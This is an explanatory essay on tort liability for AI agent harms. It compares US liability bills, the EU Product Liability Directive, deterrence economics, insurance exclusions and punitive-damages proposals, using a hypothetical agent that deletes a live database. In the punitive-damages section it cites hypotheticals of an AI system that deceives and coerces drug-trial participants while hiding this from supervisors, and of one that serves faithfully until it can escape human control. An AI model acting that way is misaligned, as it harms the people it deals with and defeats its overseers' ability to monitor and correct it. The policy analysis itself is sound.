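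The AI LEAD Act may not give companies a right to sue. It defines "person" to include companies, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section that creates the right to sue gives it to government lawyers, "an individual" and a class of individuals. In a 2012 case about a torture statute, the Supreme Court held that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. If judges read the AI LEAD Act the same way, the patients and the hourly workers could sue, but the shops, the suppliers and the database owner could not use that section themselves.

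Proximate cause is the third problem. Federal judges tend to read proximate cause in a federal statute as requiring a fairly direct connection between the conduct and the injury, as the Supreme Court did in Bank of America v. City of Miami. A judge could accept that lost wages are a financial injury and still hold that the losses of workers at a customer's customer are too remote.

These few words make a large difference to the total claims possible under the bill. If only individuals can sue and only the patients' harm is direct enough, the total is $6 million. If the workers also qualify, it is $26 million. If businesses can sue and the judge reads proximate cause broadly, it could reach $95 million, which covers every loss except the precautions in loss F.

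The bill would also weaken contractual limits like the one in Delta's agreement with CrowdStrike. A developer could not unreasonably limit its liability through its terms and conditions or its contracts with the businesses that deploy its AI. The database owner could argue that $600,000 is an unreasonable limit on a $4 million loss, while the AI company would answer that a commercial customer accepted the limit in return for a lower price. The Future of Life Institute's stricter model bill would void contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses.

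Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar claims in a much larger draft bill in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, and harm would again include financial loss. Blackburn's draft would override state AI regulation, whereas the AI LEAD Act would displace only conflicting state law and let states adopt stronger protections.

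### A federal duty of care

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, was negotiating a bill in September to create a federal duty of care for the most advanced models. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court.

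Unlike the duty in negligence, a duty that only the government can enforce might prevent accidents without compensating anyone. The senators also planned to override state AI laws. If their bill overrode state tort law too, the patients could lose a claim they have now. Passengers in the CrowdStrike outage lost their claims this way because of the Airline Deregulation Act.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced her own framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released her draft. The focus on catastrophe makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, but most cascades would fall well short of catastrophe. A day of closed shops in several states, for example, would not be a catastrophe in any ordinary sense.

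### Europe's new product rules

The European Union has already passed a law, the revised Product Liability Directive. It counts AI systems as products and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects in products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. As worded, the directive can also make a company liable for a product that it puts into use in its own business without first selling it, which would probably cover an agent like the one in the example.

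The directive gives victims considerable help with evidence. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, and can presume the product defective if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link, or both, if the victim shows that whatever is presumed is likely. A patient would not have to reconstruct how the agent mistook a live database for an old copy.

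Superseding cause also matters less under the directive. A manufacturer owes just as much when a third party's act contributed to the damage along with the defect. In the insulin example, the maker of the maintenance agent could not use the cancelled delivery to reduce what it owed the patient. Manufacturers keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove that defence. It should rarely help a company whose agent makes a familiar type of mistake, such as deleting live data.

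The directive covers much less financial loss than the Oil Pollution Act. Only individuals can claim, and they can recover for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. A family whose photographs an agent deletes can claim the cost of restoring them. The shops, suppliers and workers would get nothing, because the directive does not cover pure economic loss. The database owner would get nothing either, because it is a company and used its data professionally. Only loss B, $6 million of the $100 million total, would qualify.

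Victims may still recover losses outside the Product Liability Directive under national law. French courts can award lost income without any damage to property, and the directive does not stop them. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped victims with such claims by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's proven carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The proposal covered whatever types of damage national negligence law recognised, so a French supplier could have used it to claim lost income that the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

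In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A French supplier can still sue for its lost income, but it has to prove the company's fault and the chain of causation without the proposed presumptions.

### The measures compared

The table compares the main AI measures with the Oil Pollution Act. "Unclear" marks points that the published accounts of a proposal do not settle.

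| Measure | Must the victim prove fault? | Foreseeability and superseding cause | Strangers' lost income | Help with proof | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act | No | No foreseeability test, and a narrow defence for outsiders' acts | Covered, if it results from harm to property or nature | Victims know in advance which company must handle claims | In force since 1990 |
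| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Yes, either recklessness or a failure to set reasonable limits | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Announced in September; no reported vote |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | No | Unclear | Unclear | No need to prove a missing precaution | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Yes, or a defect at the time of sale | Keeps proximate cause and, for design claims, foreseeability | Covers financial injury, perhaps only for individuals | Courts may infer a defect from the accident | Introduced in September 2025; no reported vote |
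| Senate duty of care (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Under negotiation in September; no text seems to have followed |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No, but the product must be defective | Third parties' acts do not reduce liability | Excluded | Disclosure orders and presumptions | Applies to products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

On October 1, Roll Call described the Hawley–Murphy bill as legislation that Hawley planned to introduce, while Graham wrote that the two senators had already introduced it. Congress has passed none of the American proposals. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

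## Would the remaining liability still reward care?

The senators at the September hearing defended liability mainly as a way to make AI companies more careful. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard account of when liability has this effect. A company takes a precaution when it costs less than the liability it avoids. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, the precautions that save it money are also the ones that benefit society. If it pays for only some of the harm, it has no financial reason to prevent the rest and may take too little care.

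### A $600,000 precaution

Suppose the company behind the maintenance agent could pay people $600,000 a year to review every deletion of shared data. Their reviews would cut the yearly chance of the $100 million cascade from 2 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million, so society would gain $1 million for $600,000.

A company liable only for losses A and B, $10 million in all, would save 1 percent of that, or $100,000 a year, so it would not hire the reviewers. If its contract capped the database owner's claim at $600,000, it would save only $66,000 a year.

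Whether the reviewers are worth their $600,000 cost depends on the liability rule and how much the company would owe. Under strict liability, they lower the chance of having to pay by one percentage point, so they are worth hiring only if the company would owe more than $60 million. Under negligence, hiring them would count as due care and remove the whole 2 percent risk of having to pay, so they are worth hiring if the company would otherwise owe more than $30 million.

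| Losses the company must pay for | Total | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $10 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| A, B and E | $20 million | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| A, B and C | $40 million | $0.4 million | **$0.8 million** |
| A, B and D | $55 million | $0.55 million | **$1.1 million** |
| A, B, C and D | $85 million | **$0.85 million** | **$1.7 million** |
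| All six | $100 million | **$1 million** | **$2 million** |

Bold type marks the savings that exceed the cost of the reviewers. Here, it takes fewer successful claims to change the company's decision under negligence than under strict liability, even though strict liability sounds tougher. Letting either the contract customers (C) or the strangers (D) recover is enough under negligence, but neither group alone is enough under strict liability. Adding only the firms in E doesn't change the decision under either rule.

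The negligence column assumes that a jury would find the company careless for not hiring reviewers, but it is unclear whose losses the jury should count in the Carroll Towing formula. If it counts all $100 million, the reviewers would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year, and not hiring them is a breach. If it counts only the losses the company could be liable for, they would prevent $100,000 a year, and not hiring them is reasonable. The company would then owe nothing even to the patients, so the economic loss rule could hurt people whose own claims it does not bar.

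Marcel Kahan, a law professor, pointed out in 1989 that a careless company owes damages only for accidents that proper care would have prevented. If reviewers would have stopped half of all such cascades, and courts could always tell which half, taking care would save the company only as much under negligence as under strict liability. If courts could never tell, victims would lose every case, because an even chance is not "more likely than not". In practice, courts could often tell from the agent's log whether a reviewer would have noticed the mistake, so the true saving is probably between the two columns.

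Negligence also does less than strict liability to limit how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. With the reviewers in place, a 1 percent chance of the cascade remains, which amounts to an expected harm of $1 million a year. A company that has taken due care pays none of it. If running the agent earns the company $800,000 a year after all its costs, it will run the agent even though the expected harm is greater. Under full strict liability, the company would stop because it would expect to pay more in damages than it earns.

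Ramakrishnan gives the textbook example of a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but almost no judge would let a jury find that choice negligent. Weil has argued that negligence law similarly misses some AI risks, because some failures come from behaviour that no known precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless, and that ordinary jury instructions do not distinguish between how carefully a company acts and whether it should act at all. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that no one could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions.

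Ramakrishnan is persuasive about the release of a dangerous model. Weil's point is stronger for a routine agent that a company installs on its thousandth storage system, since a jury is unlikely to find that the company should have stopped at 999.

### When a competitor makes the sale

The calculation so far treats every dollar of lost income as a dollar lost to society. William Bishop, an English legal economist, disputed that in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982), and his objection is the best economic defence of the rule against recovery. When a shop cannot open, many of its customers buy the same things from a rival, which gains the sales the closed shop loses. Courts do not deduct the rival's gain from the damages, so a wrongdoer liable for all the lost income would pay for more harm than society suffered.

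Suppose that 60 percent of the $75 million in C and D moved to competitors in this way. Society's loss would be $55 million instead of $100 million. The reviewers would prevent $550,000 of expected harm at a cost of $600,000, so hiring them would waste $50,000 a year, but a company that had to pay the full $100 million would still hire them.

The result is sensitive to the share of lost income that moved to competitors, here 60 percent. If that share were below about 53 percent, the reviewers would again be worth their cost. Nobody could know the share precisely in advance, and even an economist examining the outage afterwards might struggle to estimate it that closely.

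The share depends on whether rivals were open and had spare goods and staff. Bishop's argument fits Porter Ranch quite well, because the families who left presumably went on buying groceries and martial arts lessons near their temporary homes. It fits the CrowdStrike outage less well. American Airlines, which recovered sooner, may have picked up some of Delta's customers, but a passenger who spent two days in an airport lost time that nobody else gained. A sale that a shop makes a day late is neither a loss nor a transfer, so it should not be included in the $75 million.

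Bishop's objection is weakest for the failures that spread furthest, because they stop competitors too. If one provider's agents managed the schedules of most shops in a region and failed, customers would have few other places to go, and perhaps only 20 percent of the lost income would reach a competitor. Society's loss would be $85 million, and the reviewers would prevent $850,000 of expected harm. Spare capacity also costs money, so a shop that keeps extra stock and staff in case its neighbour's computers fail is paying for a precaution, much like the firms in loss F.

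Even with his 60 percent, $55 million is more than five times the $10 million the company would owe for A and B. If the reviewers cost $200,000, hiring them would still benefit society because they would prevent $550,000 of expected harm. The company would still refuse because they would save it only $100,000. Bishop's argument supports awarding less than the full amount of C and D, but it does not justify awarding nothing. It also concerns only deterrence, and an hourly worker who lost $200 is not compensated when someone at another shop works a longer shift.

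### Companies that cannot pay

Liability has little effect on a firm that cannot pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause will tend to take too little care, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the firm, any further harm adds nothing to the firm's losses.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that must choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The table shows what each programme would cost the developer under strict liability, and what it would cost society, counting both the programme and the expected harm.

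| Programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2 percent | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percent | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5 percent | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1 percent | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, because more care may let it escape liability altogether. Ramakrishnan is right if juries demand the advanced programme, which the developer would adopt because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. But if juries demanded the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would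 keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy. No liability rule can make this developer spend $200 million to save at most $100 million.

The largest developers can pay large damages. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its share offering. That would cover the invented cascade more than a thousand times and an outage as costly as CrowdStrike's thirteen times, but it would not cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe. Firms that deploy agents may be unable to pay much smaller sums. A start-up with $3 million in assets could not fully compensate the patients in loss B, and would have little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

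### Insurers exclude the losses courts compensate

Insurance could solve part of this problem, because an insurer can pay claims that would bankrupt its customer. But if the storage company pays the same premium with or without reviewers, insurance removes its reason to hire them. A lower premium for companies that have reviewers would restore that reason. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that companies seeking lower premiums can help turn good safety practices into industry standards.

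Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered its mistakes by default. Insurers call this "silent AI", and it worries them because a single error can produce thousands of claims at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire production run. In January 2026 a unit of Verisk, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The definition Lyons gives includes any trained model that can create text or code. The maintenance agent would probably fall under that definition, because it has to write commands to do its work.

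General liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage, and seldom cover a stranger's lost income. The new exclusions therefore remove insurance for the kinds of loss that tort law does compensate, which here are the patients' injuries and perhaps the database owner's lost data. Without cover, a rich developer may become more careful because it must pay those claims itself, but a small firm may be unable to pay them.

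Another insurer, Berkley, went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes any use of AI from coverage in policies for company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he did not know how many insurers had adopted such terms. A lawyer quoted in the same article expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers might accept the risk for a higher premium.

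Specialist cover exists. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. One new policy offers up to $25 million and another up to $50 million, and either would cover losses A and B. But the paper finds no product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses when one widely used model fails and thousands of policyholders claim at once.

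The biggest developers also have trouble buying enough cover. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI might have as much as $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the figure differed. EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

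Victims may have their own insurance. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover income lost when, say, an AI logistics platform fails. A shop in loss C might be lucky enough to have such a policy, but its insurer would take over only the shop's own claim against the AI company, which is usually worth nothing. The insurance would therefore compensate the shop without giving the AI company any more reason to be careful.

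### Punitive damages for near misses

Economists usually recommend larger damages when a wrongdoer often escapes liability. Suppose the storage company owed the full $100 million, but victims traced the cascade to its agent only half the time. Under strict liability, the reviewers would save the company $500,000 a year, which would not be enough for it to hire them. Doubling the damages in the cases victims trace would restore the incentive.

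Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies similar reasoning to catastrophes whose damages would be too large for anyone to pay. He would have courts impose punitive damages on the developer earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

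The obvious legal problem is the award's size. Weil's award is 200 times the compensatory damages, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times compensatory damages would be constitutional. In 2007 the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk in a trillion-dollar catastrophe would be outside it. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil accepts that victims could seldom prove. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they could not remove the constitutional limits.

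A second problem is that courts would have to estimate catastrophic risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their estimates to vary widely and to ignore much of the available evidence. A developer might then get more protection from spending money on lawyers than on safety. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can examine how a particular system failed. This shows that courts would not be the only ones guessing, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate, whereas two juries could examine the same failure and reach figures a hundred times apart.

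The proposal also depends on near misses. If only one in ten deployments as dangerous as Weil's drug trial led to a successful lawsuit, a developer deciding whether to go ahead would treat a $2 billion award as an expected liability of $200 million. The court would have to award $20 billion to offset the missing cases. Weil concedes that liability works badly for catastrophes that give no warning. His essay in Noema gives the example of a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a danger. He would give most weight to small harms whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely.

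The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, because the agents did less damage than they could have. But courts generally award punitive damages only to plaintiffs who win a claim for actual harm, and Hugging Face has not brought such a claim.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with coverage that rises with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover it, or its investors to put up enough capital, could not deploy the model. This would deal with small and moderately large harms. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that if the law lets insurers exclude catastrophic risks, they almost certainly will, and those are the risks for which developers' incentives are most distorted. If the law forbade the exclusion, insurers might not offer policies at all, and the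 requirement would act as a ban for all but the richest companies.

Trout would have the government provide the insurance instead. Developers of the most powerful models would pay a fee for each training run, based on a regular survey asking experts, including the developers themselves, how likely various disasters were. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. Developers would pay the fee before any accident, and it would not depend on a near miss. The scheme's weakness is that developers would help set their own fees. Trout suggests leaving out a company's answers when calculating its fee and fining collusion, but acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

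Neither plan would do much about the lost income in C and D. It is small enough for a large company to pay, but courts refuse to award it. The 2007 ruling would also make it hard to punish the company by adding the shops' and workers' losses to the patients' damages.

### Does liability change behaviour?

All of these calculations assume that companies respond to the threat of having to pay. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) provides good evidence from Texas oil fields that they do. Small oil producers could pollute groundwater or abandon wells without plugging them, then escape the bill through bankruptcy. From late 2001, Texas required every producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee the state could use to pay for cleanup. The bond was $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells and $250,000 for one with a hundred or more.

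Producers had to comply when they renewed their annual licences, so the rule took effect for different firms in different months. This let Boomhower compare firms already under the rule with similar firms still waiting for it. His working paper reports that about 6 percent of producers left the industry at once, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut oil production by about 4 percent on average. Environmental results, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production.

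This is strong evidence about companies that would otherwise be unable to pay. It supports requiring firms to show they have money or insurance before they give an agent the power to delete shared data. But the Texas bonds covered familiar kinds of damage, and insurers could price them from decades of experience. The study also provides little evidence about a developer with $131 billion, which already has plenty to lose.

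An experiment on individuals found that tort liability had much less effect. Cardi, the torts scholar who criticised the many uses of foreseeability, ran it with Randall Penfield and Albert Yoon for *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012). They asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to engage in risky behaviour described in short scenarios. Each student was randomly given one of four versions, which differed only in the legal consequences. The threat of criminal punishment made students considerably less willing to take the risk, but the threat of a tort suit had no statistically significant effect.

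The students were predicting their own behaviour in imaginary situations, without the legal advice that companies get about these risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that a negligence rule strengthens the position of lawyers inside an AI company, because they can tell its leaders that better testing may save it from ruin. Still, an engineer deciding whether to restart a test may think about liability no more than the students did. To influence that decision, the company has to turn the threat of liability into rules and budgets.

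Damages may also be a small part of what companies fear. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies that found the damage lawsuits do to companies' reputations deters them more than the money does. He also cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped to start car recalls, because plaintiffs' lawyers investigate designs and find faults. An AI company's internal messages about a skipped test could embarrass it even in a case worth only $10 million. OpenAI announced stricter controls in July 2026, before LASST or California had sued, which suggests that publicity had some effect without a judgment. But the threat of exposure disappears if the victims have no claim strong enough to reach discovery.

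Liability can also make companies withdraw from useful work. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines one example. Around 1990, a small company's jaw implants began to fail. The company went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, which did not depend on those suppliers in the same way. Patenting in implants fell by about a third relative to the other devices. Patenting of the materials themselves did not change significantly.

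Developers of general-purpose models are in a position a little like DuPont's. A hospital scheduling firm may account for a tiny part of a developer's sales but a large part of its possible liability, so the developer could decide to stop serving hospitals. Patients might then wait longer for operations because the software to schedule those operations was never built. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason, since under negligence a jury can consider benefits the developer is not paid for. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits directly.

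The comparison is limited because DuPont had no control over the implants' design and could do little to make them safer. Its main choice was whether to sell. A developer can train its model to ask before deleting anything, and can see more of what its customers' agents are doing. The more a supplier can do to prevent the harm, the more likely it is to respond to liability by taking care instead of leaving the market.
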